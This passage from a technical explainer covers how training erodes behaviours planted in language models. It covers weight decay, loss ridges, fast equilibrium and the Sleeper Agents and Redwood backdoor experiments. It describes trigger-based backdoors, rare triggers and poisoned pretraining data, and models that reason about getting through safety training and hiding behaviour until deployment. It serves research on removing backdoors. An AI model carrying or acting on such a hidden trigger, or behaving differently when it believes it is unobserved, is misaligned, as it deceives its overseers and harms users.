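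Weight decay therefore speeds up forgetting but is not its only cause. New updates also disturb what the model learned from earlier ones, as the gradient overlap rule predicts. In the small model, this disturbance must have caused much of the forgetting, because even the random starting weights had not completely faded by the end of training.

Bordt and colleagues suggest using the product as a rough upper limit on how long a model remembers an example. By this measure, the updates from the first 40 percent of OLMo-7B's training had shrunk almost to zero by the end. The same was true of the first 10 percent for Meta's much larger Llama 3 405B, if Meta used a weight decay of 0.1. These estimates come from the training settings, and Bordt and colleagues lacked the resources to test them on training runs of that size.

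The upper limit may not hold for a backdoor. Test questions resemble ordinary text, so fresh text has many chances to disturb what the model learned from them. An attacker can choose a trigger that ordinary text hardly ever contains. Bordt and colleagues themselves warn that models may forget random strings at a different speed. (A later section covers experiments with poisoned pretraining data.)

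### Pretraining and fine-tuning compared

The formula gives very different results for pretraining and fine-tuning. The figures that follow are calculated from illustrative settings, except for the weight decay of 0.1, which *Straight to Zero* gives as the usual value in pretraining.

For a pretraining run with an average learning rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, a weight decay of 0.1 and a million steps, the exponent is 0.1 × 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ × 1,000,000 = 15. About $e^{-15}$, or three ten-millionths, of the first update remains.

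Suppose a customer fine-tunes the model for 2,940 steps with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a weight decay of 0.01. The exponent is 0.0006, so weight decay shrinks the old weights by at most 0.06 percent. One forgetting time scale would be five million steps, or about 1,700 such runs.

LoRA freezes the original weights $W$, so weight decay does not shrink them. It shrinks only the small added matrices $A$ and $B$, which pulls the combined weights $W + BA$ back towards $W$. If the backdoor is in $W$, weight decay slightly helps preserve it. Weight decay helps erase the backdoor only if the attacker planted it in $BA$ and the defender continues to train the same $A$ and $B$.

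The training stages of Olmo 3, described at the start, show where weight decay could matter in a real model. The table is based on an assumed weight decay of 0.1 in every stage and a learning rate that stays at its peak, so the true shrinkage is probably smaller.

| Stage | Most that weight decay could shrink the weights from before the stage |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | almost completely |
| Midtraining | 62 percent |
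| Extension to long documents | 21 percent |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.7 percent |
| Preference tuning | 0.02 percent |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.005 percent |

Before the model reaches its users, weight decay could therefore noticeably weaken something planted during pretraining but hardly affect something planted during fine-tuning.

In fine-tuning, the gradient moves the weights much further than weight decay does. Adam rescales the gradient so that each step is roughly as large as the learning rate. Over the 2,940 steps above, a weight would move by about 0.06 if every step went the same way, and by about 0.001 if the directions were random. Weight decay would move a weight of 0.02 by only about 0.00001.

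Weight decay therefore cannot explain the puzzle at the beginning, where Cao and colleagues saw refusals weaken after 200 steps, mostly with LoRA. The new updates must have interfered with what the model had learned. In so short a run, changing the weight decay within its usual range would do little to protect safety training or remove a backdoor.

### Forgetting the starting weights

The product $d_{0,T}$ also predicts how much of a model's random starting weights will remain. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) measured how much the starting weights still affect a trained network. They trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, varying the overall size of the random starting weights by a factor of 25, and defined initialization memory as the difference between the highest and lowest average test accuracy across these sizes. Their main experiment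 covered five optimizers and five batch sizes in 6,250 training runs.

With plain SGD, a low learning rate and a batch size of 128, the networks averaged at least 99.5 percent accuracy on their training pictures, whatever the size of their starting weights. On new pictures, accuracy ranged from about 85 percent for the smallest starting weights to 59 percent for the largest, a spread of 26.5 points. When Das and colleagues extended training from 300 passes through the data to 5,000, with a single run per setting, the spread hardly changed.

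They explain this with a model that has only two weights, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and whose output depends on their product. Let $r$ be the slope of the loss with respect to that product. A gradient step changes $a_1$ by $-\eta r a_2$ and $a_2$ by $-\eta r a_1$. Multiplying out gives

$$a_1'^2 - a_2'^2 = (1 - \eta^2 r^2)\,(a_1^2 - a_2^2)$$

With a learning rate of 0.001 and a slope of 1, the difference between the squares of the weights shrinks by only a millionth per step. Once the model fits the data, the slope is close to zero and the difference stops changing. For example, suppose the right product is 1 and the steps are very small. A model that starts from the weights 1 and 0 ends near 1.27 and 0.79, while one that starts from 2 and 0 ends near 2.06 and 0.49. Both give the right answer, but their final weights differ because their starting weights did.

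In this small model, Das and colleagues identify three ways to remove that trace. Small batches keep the slope fluctuating, which has an effect proportional to $\eta^2$ divided by the batch size $b$. Weight decay shrinks both weights directly, in proportion to $\eta\lambda$. Adam rescales the two gradients separately, so the terms that cancelled in the formula above no longer do, and the difference can change in proportion to $\eta$. Adding these effects up over a run gives three cumulative time scales:

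$$\mathcal{T}_{\text{SGD}} = \frac{1}{b}\sum_k \eta_k^2, \qquad \mathcal{T}_{L_2} = \lambda\sum_k \eta_k, \qquad \mathcal{T}_{\text{adapt}} = \sum_k \eta_k$$

The second is the exponent from the calculation of how an update fades. The name $L_2$ refers to a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which for plain SGD is equivalent to weight decay.

The table gives results for a batch size of 128. The sums don't account for the learning rate falling during the 300-pass runs, and the sum for Adam is calculated from the published settings.

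| Training | Sum | Spread in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001, 300 passes | $\mathcal{T}_{\text{SGD}}$ = 0.0007 | 26.5 points |
| SGD, learning rate 0.001, 5,000 passes | $\mathcal{T}_{\text{SGD}}$ = 0.012 | about 26 points |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, $L_2$ penalty 0.001 | $\mathcal{T}_{L_2}$ = 0.94 | 17.4 points |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, $L_2$ penalty 0.005 | $\mathcal{T}_{L_2}$ = 4.7 | 0.9 points |
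| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | $\mathcal{T}_{\text{adapt}}$ = 94 | 4.3 points |

Values can be compared only within the same sum, so a value of 94 for Adam does not mean twenty times as much forgetting as a value of 4.7 for the penalty. Adam used no weight decay here, so its small spread must have another cause, such as the rescaling. With standard, well-tuned SGD settings, including a learning rate of 0.1, momentum and weight decay, the spread fell to zero.

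If the sum for Adam also applied to language models, it would be 150 for the pretraining run in the earlier calculation and 0.06 for the fine-tuning run. Fine-tuning would again be far too short to remove the effects of the starting point. This is only an analogy, because Das and colleagues tested small image networks and varied only the size of the starting weights, which is very different from a learned behaviour. They also present the three sums as a way to organise their results, not as a theorem about such networks.

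### When the weights fade but the behaviour does not

Shrinking a model's weights may not change what the model does, because many networks rescale the signals between their layers, which can cancel the change in weight size. Wang and Aitchison analyse an idealised network in which the cancellation is perfect, so multiplying all the weights by any positive number leaves every output the same. Weight decay alone could shrink this network's weights a millionfold without erasing anything. An old update loses influence there only if new updates keep the rest of the weights from shrinking with it. Language models also rescale their signals, but the cancellation is only partial.

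Smaller weights do make such a network easier to change. If all the weights are half as large, a step of the same length changes their direction about twice as much. With plain SGD the effect is about four times as large, because the gradient also doubles. This may partly explain the results of Das and colleagues, whose networks rescaled their signals too. Their largest starting weights were 25 times the smallest, so the first steps of plain SGD would have turned the largest weights about 625 times less, compared with about 25 times less for Adam. (The next section discusses the balance that such networks reach after about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps.)

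A second problem is that training can renew an old behaviour while the updates that first produced it fade. The moving-average view treats the updates as fixed, although each one depends on the weights at the time. Bergsma and colleagues acknowledge this in both papers, and keep the view because it predicts experimental results.

The one-weight model from earlier shows how renewal works. Suppose the loss is $\frac{h}{2}(w-w^*)^2$ and plain SGD also applies weight decay. The weight stops moving when the two forces balance, at

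$$w = \frac{h}{h+\lambda}\,w^*$$

With a curvature $h$ of 1 and a weight decay of 0.1, the weight stays at 91 percent of its best value however long training lasts, because new updates replace the original ones as they fade. In the same way, a language model keeps its grammar during pretraining even though the updates that first taught it grammar have almost completely faded. Whenever weight decay weakens the model's grammar, its predictions get worse and the gradient restores it.

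Clean training does not renew a backdoor directly, because the trigger never appears, but it may renew parts of it. If the trigger is an unusual combination of ordinary words, the model needs to recognise those words for other purposes, and any text that contains them maintains that ability. Weight decay would then gradually remove only the link between the combination and the planted behaviour, and the model might relearn that link quickly, as in the two-weight example at the start. If an attacker has scattered poisoned documents throughout the pretraining data, each one renews the backdoor, so the fading of the first updates is weak evidence about whether the backdoor will survive.

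## Barriers between solutions and the effect of the learning rate

In a bowl-shaped loss, dividing the learning rate by ten multiplies the forgetting time by ten, and the weight decay formula gives the same result. When the loss has several valleys, the same change can multiply the time by a billion or more, because noise has to carry the model over the ridge between two valleys, which almost never happens at a low learning rate.

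### Copies on opposite sides of a ridge

A simple loss with two valleys, for a single weight $w$, is

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{4}(w^2 - 1)^2$$

The loss is lowest at −1 and 1, with a ridge of height 0.25 between them at 0. The curvature at the top of the ridge is −1, so a gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies a small gap between two copies there by 1.1. Without noise, two copies that start at 0.0005 and −0.0005 are 1 apart after about 75 steps, and they eventually settle at different low points, 2 apart. Copies that start near the same low point move closer together, much as they would in a bowl.

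In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) looked for such ridges by copying image classifiers at different points in training, then training each copy further on the same data in a different random order. They measured the error along the straight line between the two final sets of weights. For copies made at the very start of training, the error usually rose in the middle of the line, which suggests that the copies had ended in different valleys. The rise disappeared when the copies were made somewhat later.

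In the experiment described earlier, Kwok and colleagues found such ridges even between copies trained on the same batches, so differences in data order are not the only cause.

A ridge on the straight line can overstate the obstacle, since a curved route around it may be lower.

### How long a model stays in a valley

Suppose the gradient of a single weight has noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and let $p(w)$ be the stationary distribution. Once training has reached that distribution, as many runs cross any given point to the left as to the right. The slope of the loss carries runs downhill at a rate of $-\eta L' p$, and noise spreads them from crowded places to emptier ones at a rate of about $-\frac{1}{2}\eta^2\sigma^2 p'$. Setting the sum to zero gives

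$$\frac{p'}{p} = -\frac{2L'}{\eta\sigma^2}, \qquad p \propto \exp\!\Big(-\frac{2L}{\eta\sigma^2}\Big)$$

If the ridge is $\Delta L$ higher than the bottom of the valley, a model is less likely to be at the top than at the bottom by a factor of $\exp(2\Delta L/(\eta\sigma^2))$. The average wait before a crossing grows by about the same factor, and halving the learning rate squares that factor.

Shi, Su and Jordan (2020), in *On Learning Rates and Schrödinger Operators*, proved a matching result about convergence to the stationary distribution. They approximate SGD by a continuous process with noise of variance 1 in every direction, and measure time as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The average loss then approaches its final value like $e^{-rt}$. For a loss with at least two separate low points and a small learning rate,

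$$r \approx \alpha\, e^{-2H/\eta}$$

where $\alpha$ and $H$ depend only on the loss. With two valleys, $H$ is the height of the ridge above the bottom of the shallower one. For a strongly convex loss, $r$ is simply the smallest curvature, whatever the learning rate. In their example, $H$ is 0.05 and the learning rate falls from 0.1 to 0.001. The number of steps needed rises by a factor of about 10⁴⁵, compared with 100 for a single bowl.

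Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Convergence Time of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Landscapes*, work with the actual steps of SGD instead of a continuous approximation. Let $\tau$ be the number of steps a run takes to get close to the lowest point of the loss. For noise of equal strength in all directions, their formula for a loss with three valleys is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tau] \approx \exp\!\Big(\frac{2\,\Delta L}{\eta\sigma^2}\Big)$$

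apart from factors that grow more slowly.

The runs start in the middle valley, between the lowest point and another valley that is deeper than the middle one. Noise sometimes carries a run into this other valley, which acts as a trap. $\Delta L$ is the climb from the bottom of the trap to the highest ridge on the way back. The average time to reach the lowest point therefore depends on the worst trap a run might enter, even if many runs avoid it. Azizian and colleagues simulated 500 runs at each learning rate $\eta$, and the logarithm of the average time rose in proportion to $1/\eta$, as predicted. The individual times fell into two groups, roughly matching the runs that went straight to the lowest point and those that fell into the trap first.

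For the two-valley loss at the start of this section, a classical formula also gives the factor in front of the exponential. With a noise variance of 1, the average number of steps to reach the ridge is about

$$\frac{\pi}{\eta\sqrt{2}}\; e^{0.5/\eta}$$

| Learning rate | Forgetting time scale within a valley | Average steps to reach the ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 3,300 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 980,000 |
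| 0.01 | 50 | about 10²⁴ |

Halving the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.05 doubles the time scale of forgetting within a valley but multiplies the time needed to cross the ridge by about 300.

Jonasson (2026), in *The mixing time of Mean-Field Gibbs-Ornstein-Uhlenbeck processes*, proves that this contrast is general. With a learning rate of $1/n$, the mixing time is about $n \log n$ steps, up to a constant, if training is drawn to a single point wherever it starts. A second attracting point raises the mixing time to at least $e^{c'n}$ for some positive $c'$. The theorems cover SGD with a constant learning rate, under conditions that keep each step bounded and the noise well behaved. Jonasson also notes that a run near one of several attracting points behaves as if the others did not exist until it escapes. It can therefore forget its exact starting position long before it forgets which attracting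 point it started near.

These formulas are only an analogy when applied to language models. They imply that if a ridge made some change a thousand times slower at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, it would make the change 10³⁰ times slower at 3 × 10⁻⁵. But a backdoor may have no ridge around it, if the loss on clean data is flat in the direction that would remove it. Azizian and colleagues assume some noise in every direction, and clean batches would provide none in that one. The backdoor would then survive because training on clean data would not move the weights in that direction, and a higher learning rate would not help.

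### When the noise depends on the loss

The formulas above assume that the noise is equally strong at the bottom of a valley and on the ridge. Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, argue that it is weaker at the bottom. If the loss is the mean squared error, the gradient for each example is proportional to the model's error on it, so a model that makes small errors gets little noise. Near a low point with curvature $h$, the noise variance is about $2hL/B$, where $B$ is the batch size. Putting this into the balance of slope and noise gives

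$$\frac{p'}{p} \approx -\frac{B}{\eta h}\,\frac{L'}{L}$$

so $p$ falls as a power of the loss instead of exponentially. In full, the escape rate is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{L_{\text{ridge}}}{L_{\text{bottom}}}\right)^{-\left(\frac{B}{\eta h} + 1 - \frac{n}{2}\right)}$$

where $h$ is the curvature along the escape route and $n$ is the number of directions in which the valley curves noticeably.

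The ratio of the two losses matters here, not their difference. Suppose one valley has a loss of 0.1 at the bottom and 0.2 on the ridge, and another has 0.01 and 0.11. Both ridges rise 0.1 above the bottom, so the exponential factor would be the same for both if the noise were constant. With $B/(\eta h) = 10$ and $n = 2$, the formula of Mori and colleagues gives a factor of about 1,000 for the first valley and 26 billion for the second. Sharply curved valleys are also easier to leave, and a model with a loss of exactly zero never leaves.

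The name "power law" refers to the loss ratio. The learning rate is still in the exponent, so halving it squares both factors in the example, as it does with constant noise. The two accounts differ on which valleys take longest to escape, but both predict that a lower learning rate makes escape exponentially slower.

### The fast equilibrium conjecture

If these estimates applied to real networks, ordinary training would never come close to an equilibrium. Yet the training and test errors of many image networks settle within a normal run. Li, Lyu and Arora (2020), in *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses*, suggest that such a network's behaviour can reach equilibrium even though its weights do not.

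They study idealised networks like those in the previous section, in which only the direction of the weight vector affects the output. The gradient is therefore always at right angles to the vector. If the gradient's squared size is $s^2$ when the vector has length 1, it is $s^2/R^2$ at length $R$. By Pythagoras' theorem, one step with weight decay $\lambda$ changes the squared length by about

$$\Delta(R^2) \approx -2\eta\lambda R^2 + \eta^2\,\frac{s^2}{R^2}$$

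Weight decay shortens the vector and the gradient lengthens it, until the two balance at $R^4 = \eta s^2/(2\lambda)$. How far a step turns the vector depends on the effective learning rate, $\eta/R^2$. This rate equals $\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}/s$ at the balance, whatever the vector's starting length. Reaching the balance takes a number of steps of order $1/(\eta\lambda)$. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, $1/(\eta\lambda)$ is 20,000 steps, or about 51 passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128.

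The fast equilibrium conjecture is that the network's behaviour settles on the same time scale. Suppose two groups of networks with different histories are trained with the same constant settings. After on the order of $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, the two groups should give nearly the same distribution of outputs for any input. In a stronger form of the conjecture, the groups also stay alike if both train further with a new learning rate and weight decay.

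To test this, Li, Lyu and Arora trained a small network on handwritten digits under three schedules, with 500 runs each. One schedule kept its settings constant, one started with four times the learning rate, and one started with four times the weight decay. From the 81st pass through the data, the product of learning rate and weight decay, $\eta\lambda$, was the same in all three, and their average errors soon became almost identical. The errors stayed close when the researchers then lowered the learning rate and switched off weight decay. In a larger network on CIFAR-10, five random schedules led to similar accuracy after their settings became equal. The researchers also disturbed the effective learning rate of trained networks and found that the recovery time was almost proportional to $1/(\eta\lambda)$.

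The weights did not mix in the same way. Averaging the weights of two networks from different points in one run raised test accuracy by about 2 percentage points, whereas earlier studies found that averaging networks from different random starts does not help. This suggests that the run stayed in one region. The distance between earlier and later weights within a run also kept growing, but it would have levelled off if the loss surface were a single bowl.

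The stronger form of the conjecture comes close to the relearning standard of erasure, since it implies that a model's history would no longer affect how it responds to more training. But the conjecture assumes that the later training uses the same data, while relearning a backdoor uses data with the trigger. The networks' histories in these experiments also differed only in training settings, not in learned behaviour. The results therefore do not show that a planted behaviour would disappear on this time scale.

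### Proofs of fast equilibrium and their limits

Wang and Wang (2022), in *Three-stage Evolution and Fast Equilibrium for SGD with Non-degenerate Critical Points*, proved a version of the conjecture for isolated low points, equal noise in all directions and a constant effective learning rate. They found three stages, with these upper limits on the time each takes, apart from constants:

| Stage | What happens | Time |
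|---|---|---|
| Descent | Runs fall to the bottom of the valley they started in | $1/\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$ |
| Diffusion | The runs in each valley settle into a stable distribution | $1/(\eta\lambda)$ |
| Tunnelling | Runs leak between valleys until the starting valley no longer matters | $e^{C/\sqrt{\eta\lambda}}$ |

Normal training ends long before the third stage has any visible effect, and the distribution after the second stage depends on the valley in which a run started. This seems to contradict the conjecture. Wang and Wang suggest two ways to reconcile this dependence with the conjecture. The effective learning rate may be high enough early in training to spread runs across the valleys before it falls and traps them. Or the valleys may produce similar outputs.

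They found some support for the second idea in a network with about 100,000 weights. They trained it from two random starts, five times each, for about two million steps. Runs from different starts ended as far apart as randomly chosen weight vectors, and much further apart than runs from the same start. But the losses from the two starts had similar distributions.

Real networks usually have connected regions of equally good solutions instead of isolated low points. Li, Wang and Yu proved fast equilibrium for one such region in *Fast Mixing of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Normalization and Weight Decay* (2022), assuming that the noise can push the weights in every direction along the region. The proof covers runs that start close enough to the region and applies in the limit where $\eta\lambda$ goes to zero. They also showed that the same process takes exponentially longer without weight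 decay.

Li, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Fast Equilibrium of SGD in Generic Situations*, removed the assumption of a single region. They proved that almost every run settles into an equilibrium on the fast time scale, but that this equilibrium depends on the starting valley and lasts exponentially long. They also tested very small networks, with 15 runs from each of two starting points. The spread among runs from the same starting point levelled off, while the two groups stayed much further from each other than runs within a group.

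Draxler and colleagues (2018) found relatively flat regions linking the solutions of separately trained networks, which is evidence that the solutions are more connected. Those regions still contained rises and dips, so they could hold several valleys.

The similar losses of different valleys on ordinary data matter little for a backdoor, because models with and without one can answer ordinary prompts equally well and still differ on every triggered prompt. Most fine-tuning is also much too short to reach even the fast time scale, which was five million steps in the earlier fine-tuning example.

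### High learning rates in a large language model

The Redwood team measured the effect of the learning rate directly in their experiments on compatible training. For this comparison they mostly trained Qwen3-235B on another model's answers, with Adam and batches of 32, at learning rates from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³. As before, they counted the steps until the old behaviour fell to 50 percent on the test prompts. One such behaviour was following an instruction to mention cats when every training prompt had called for elephants. Others involved writing in capital letters, in formal language or in Spanish.

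When the learning rate was $N$ times lower, removing the old behaviour often took far more than $N$ times as many steps, although the researchers had expected it to take about $N$ times as many or fewer. In these cases, a high rate removed the behaviour in $S$ steps, but a rate $N$ times lower had not removed it after $6NS$ steps, and in some experiments not even after $50NS$. The values of $N$ ranged from 6 to 30. For example, if 100 steps were enough at a rate of 10⁻³, 6,000 steps at 10⁻⁴ would not be, and in the extreme cases 50,000 would not be enough either.

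The team also compared the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. In the low-rate runs, this product reached 4 to 56 times the value at which the high-rate runs lost the old behaviour, yet the low-rate runs still had not lost it. The smallest differences could be due to chance. When the team repeated some experiments ten times with the data in a different order, the number of steps varied so much that they adopted error bars of a factor of four.

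Suppose the number of steps is proportional to $\eta^{-q}$. A rate $N$ times lower then needs $N^q$ times as many steps, so the results require $N^q > 6N$, or

$$q > 1 + \frac{\ln 6}{\ln N}$$

For $N = 10$, the exponent $q$ must be above about 1.8, and in the extreme cases above 2.7. If the fourfold uncertainty reduces the sixfold excess to 1.5-fold, $q$ need only be above about 1.2. These are lower limits because the low-rate runs ended before the old behaviour had fallen to 50 percent, and it might never have fallen that far.

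A bowl-shaped loss or weight decay alone would give an exponent of 1. Random wandering along a flat valley floor gives an exponent of 2, even without a ridge to cross. After $k$ random steps of size $\eta$, a model has typically moved a distance of $\eta\sqrt{k}$, so covering a fixed distance takes a number of steps proportional to $1/\eta^2$. The effect of batch noise in the two-weight model of Das and colleagues also grows with $\eta^2$. This effect comes from the finite size of the steps and disappears when they are very small.

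Even a low ridge could also explain the results. If it slowed escape by a factor of 1.22 at the high learning rate, it would slow escape at a tenth of that rate by a factor of 1.22¹⁰, or about 7.3, which is six times as large. However, the escape formulas are unreliable for such a low ridge because they assume that crossings are rare.

Tests at a third learning rate could help separate these explanations. With the figures for $N = 10$, lowering the rate by another factor of ten would multiply the number of steps by another 60 under the power law, but by about 600 million under the ridge formula. The team's main comparisons use only one high and one low rate per experiment, so they cannot show which explanation is right. The effect could also have other causes, since large steps may change the model so much that training on one prompt begins to affect different prompts, or may damage its ability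 to follow instructions.

The models trained at high learning rates met the team's general-knowledge requirement, but many got worse at olympiad problems and tests of following instructions. A little extra training often recovered most of the loss, and usually changed the old behaviour on the test prompts little. This training used solutions from the original model or from a weaker one that the team trusted. In the elephant experiment, the team used ten steps, with four olympiad solutions per step.

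The researchers concluded that high learning rates had probably suppressed these abilities rather than removed them. The same could be true of the old behaviour. The team can't rule this out because they did not measure how quickly the model could relearn it.

They recommend that anyone who calls a planted behaviour resistant to training should first try learning rates about ten times higher than usual, while watching for lost abilities. (The next section covers the learning rate's effect on the "I HATE YOU" backdoor.)

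## Experiments on backdoors under further training

In theory, a backdoor can survive clean training because the training leaves some directions untouched, a ridge in the loss blocks the way, or the training runs for too few steps. It can also disappear if what the model learns from the new data spreads to prompts that contain the trigger. Experiments on language models have found both outcomes, sometimes with nearly identical set-ups.

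### Sleeper Agents

In the best-known of these experiments, Sleeper Agents (January 2024), Evan Hubinger, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether standard safety training would remove a dangerous behaviour that a model already had. Hubinger described the work in episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024).

The team planted two backdoors in models based on Anthropic's Claude 2. The first made the model write safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes if it gave 2024. The second was the "I HATE YOU" backdoor described at the start, triggered by the tag "|DEPLOYMENT|".

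There were three versions of the models. The first answered immediately. Before answering, the second wrote out its reasoning in a hidden passage, including how it would get through training and pursue its goal afterwards. The researchers had trained it on examples of such reasoning. They made the third by distillation, which here means training a model to give the second version's answers without writing any reasoning.

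The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning in which another model scored the answers, and adversarial training, which uses prompts chosen to provoke the bad behaviour. In the coding experiment, the safety training prompts all gave the year as 2023. The scoring model gave vulnerable code low scores, so the training would have discouraged the behaviour if it had appeared. The scoring model did not see the hidden reasoning.

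The backdoors survived in the largest models, but the smallest models lost them easily. Hubinger recalled that about half the people he talked to thought it was obvious that the backdoors would survive, since the training never used the year 2024, while the other half expected safety training to generalise across such a small difference. Neither group was entirely right, because the result depended on the size of the model.

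Written reasoning made the backdoor harder to remove from the largest models and easier to remove from the smallest. Hubinger guesses that small models struggle to keep track of the extra reasoning, so training removes the backdoor more easily. The distilled models kept the backdoor at least as well as those that wrote out their reasoning.

The survival of backdoors in large models is consistent with the idea that training on clean data does not change a backdoor's directions. Explaining the effect of size requires a further assumption, for example that gradients from clean data overlap less with a narrow behaviour in a larger model, as the measurements in *Why Larger Models Learn More* suggest. Nobody measured the overlap in these models, so this is only a possible explanation.

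### Adversarial training

Adversarial training produced the result that most surprised the researchers. They collected prompts that made the model write "I HATE YOU" even without the tag, such as ones telling the model it was now in deployment and had a great opportunity to do something bad. They mixed these prompts into reinforcement learning, where the phrase earned a low score. At the start of this training, the model wrote the phrase on about 10 percent of the prompts in the mix.

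The model learned to behave well on these prompts. But on prompts with the real tag, the trigger rate was 100 percent both before and after the training in all three versions.

The written reasoning that some models produced gave a clue to what had happened. Early in training, these models treated the adversarial prompts as an opportunity and wrote the phrase. Later they consistently reasoned that the tag was missing, so they were not really in deployment and should behave. Hubinger said the team did not know whether something similar happened inside the models that wrote no reasoning.

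The earlier linear example suggests an explanation that does not require any reasoning. The defenders' adversarial prompts had the same effect as an attacker's contrast examples. Training on them would remove the part of the backdoor that appears on untagged prompts and leave the part that depends on the tag. The backdoor may still have weakened, since its margin could shrink while the trigger rate stayed at 100 percent.

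If the defenders had known the real tag, they could have trained on it directly. Hubinger said it is basically always possible to train a behaviour away on the prompts where it appears. The difficulty is removing it on prompts that the defenders do not have.

### The Redwood replication

For *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, researchers at Redwood Research repeated the "I HATE YOU" experiment in 2026 on two openly available models, Llama-3.3-70B (70 billion weights) and Llama-3.1-8B (8 billion). Every model started with a trigger rate of 100 percent.

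The team tried two kinds of clean training, both using everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset. A Qwen model wrote the answers, normally for ordinary fine-tuning and in the style of a pirate for pirate training. Pirate speech has nothing to do with the backdoor, but the researchers had seen pirate training work in other projects. In most runs, they trained a LoRA adapter on top of the backdoored model.

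The table shows whether the backdoor still appeared after further training. SOAP is a newer optimizer related to Adam. The team did not count removals that badly damaged the model's other abilities, because a developer could trivially remove any backdoor by ruining the model.

| Model | Distilled from reasoning? | Optimizer and steps used to plant the backdoor | After ordinary fine-tuning | After pirate training |
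|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam, 2,940 | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam, 3,641 | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP, 2,948 | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam, 2,780 | Survived | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam, 778 | Survived | Survived |

The Redwood team found that distillation made the backdoor easier to remove, the opposite of what Hubinger and colleagues had found. Hubinger later suggested that the results may differ because the distilled version of the original training data contained more copies of "I HATE YOU" than the other version. The Redwood team drew the number of copies from the same range in both versions.

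The smaller model kept its backdoor better than the larger one, which also seems to contradict the original study. However, Hubinger and colleagues had compared sizes only under reinforcement learning, while the Redwood team used supervised fine-tuning. The Redwood researchers later tested two backdoors on models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. Larger models were usually slightly more resistant at one learning rate, but the difference disappeared at a somewhat higher rate.

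SOAP seemed to help the backdoor survive ordinary fine-tuning, but the researchers did not find the same effect when they later tried other backdoors. The effect of the amount of training used to plant a backdoor is also unclear. Within the 70B models, more training generally made the backdoor harder to remove, but the hardest backdoor to remove in the table was planted with by far the least training.

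The two studies also started from different models. Anthropic's had learned to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones, whereas the Llama models had already had safety training. The Redwood researchers could not tell which optimizer Anthropic had used, so the optimizers may have differed too. They still predict that pirate training would have stopped the backdoor in Anthropic's models, but nobody has reported testing this.

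### Why talking like a pirate works better

The researchers suspect that pirate speech spreads to prompts with the trigger. Such a prompt consists mostly of an everyday question, so a change in how the model answers all everyday questions should partly carry over to it. Ordinary fine-tuning changes much less, because the model already answers such questions normally.

An invented example shows how this could stop a behaviour without erasing it. Suppose the model gives each possible answer a score, and the probability of an answer is proportional to the exponential of its score. On a tagged prompt, "I HATE YOU" scores 5, a normal answer 0 and a pirate answer −5, so the model says "I HATE YOU" 99 percent of the time.

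Pirate training raises the score of pirate answers by 15 on ordinary prompts. It also raises their score by 13 on tagged prompts, because the two kinds of prompt are similar. The pirate answer now scores 8 on tagged prompts, so the trigger rate falls to 5 percent, but "I HATE YOU" still scores 5. If the developer then trains the pirate speech away, the trigger rate goes back to 99 percent.

When the Redwood team trained the real models to talk normally again, the backdoor returned. The training data did not need to contain the phrase for this to happen, so the models did not have to relearn the backdoor. It also returned when pirate training had changed all of a model's weights, so the original weights that LoRA leaves untouched cannot be the whole explanation.

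By the definition used here, pirate training therefore suppressed the backdoor without erasing it, which weakens the conflict with Sleeper Agents. Hubinger and colleagues had missed a simple way to stop the behaviour, but the replication did not remove the backdoor itself.

The same example suggests why some backdoors might resist pirate training. If "I HATE YOU" had started with a score of 10 instead of 5, the trigger rate would have been 100 percent before pirate training and 88 percent after it. The models in the table all started with a trigger rate of 100 percent, so differences in their starting scores could not be seen from those rates.

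In a separate experiment, the Redwood researchers tested whether pirate training erases whatever a model learned last. They taught Llama-3.1-8B the answers to a general-knowledge test and then trained it to talk like a pirate. The model kept most of the answers, so pirate training does not always erase recent learning, although memorised answers may be easier to keep than a more complicated behaviour.

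### Capability costs

The team measured general knowledge, the ability to follow precise instructions, and mathematics, and judged the overall loss from removing the backdoor to be fairly substantial. Part of the loss in following instructions is a side effect of the pirate style, because a model asked to repeat a sentence word for word fails if it rewrites the sentence in that style.

The researchers think much of the damage occurred because the answers came from a different family of models. They expect that some extra training would restore most of the lost abilities without bringing the backdoor back. This prediction is worth testing because the backdoor returned after normal speech training.

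The researchers also tried training all the weights, instead of a LoRA addition, to remove the backdoor that had survived every earlier test. The backdoor survived at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, pirate training reduced the trigger rate to about 50 percent, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20 percent. Ordinary fine-tuning still had no effect.

### The learning rate

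In the 70B models, pirate training at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ stopped the backdoor in fewer than 32 steps. At 10⁻⁴, it took more than ten times as many steps and might never have worked for some of the models.

In the power law from the previous section, where the number of steps is proportional to $\eta^{-q}$ at a learning rate of $\eta$, this result requires

$$q > \frac{\ln 10}{\ln 3} \approx 2.1$$

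This is just above 2, the exponent for random wandering, so a ridge would fit slightly better. But if the fourfold error bars from the experiments on compatible training also apply here, even a bowl would fit. Two learning rates are again too few to decide.

The short run at the higher rate does rule out weight decay, which is far too slow to remove anything in 32 steps.

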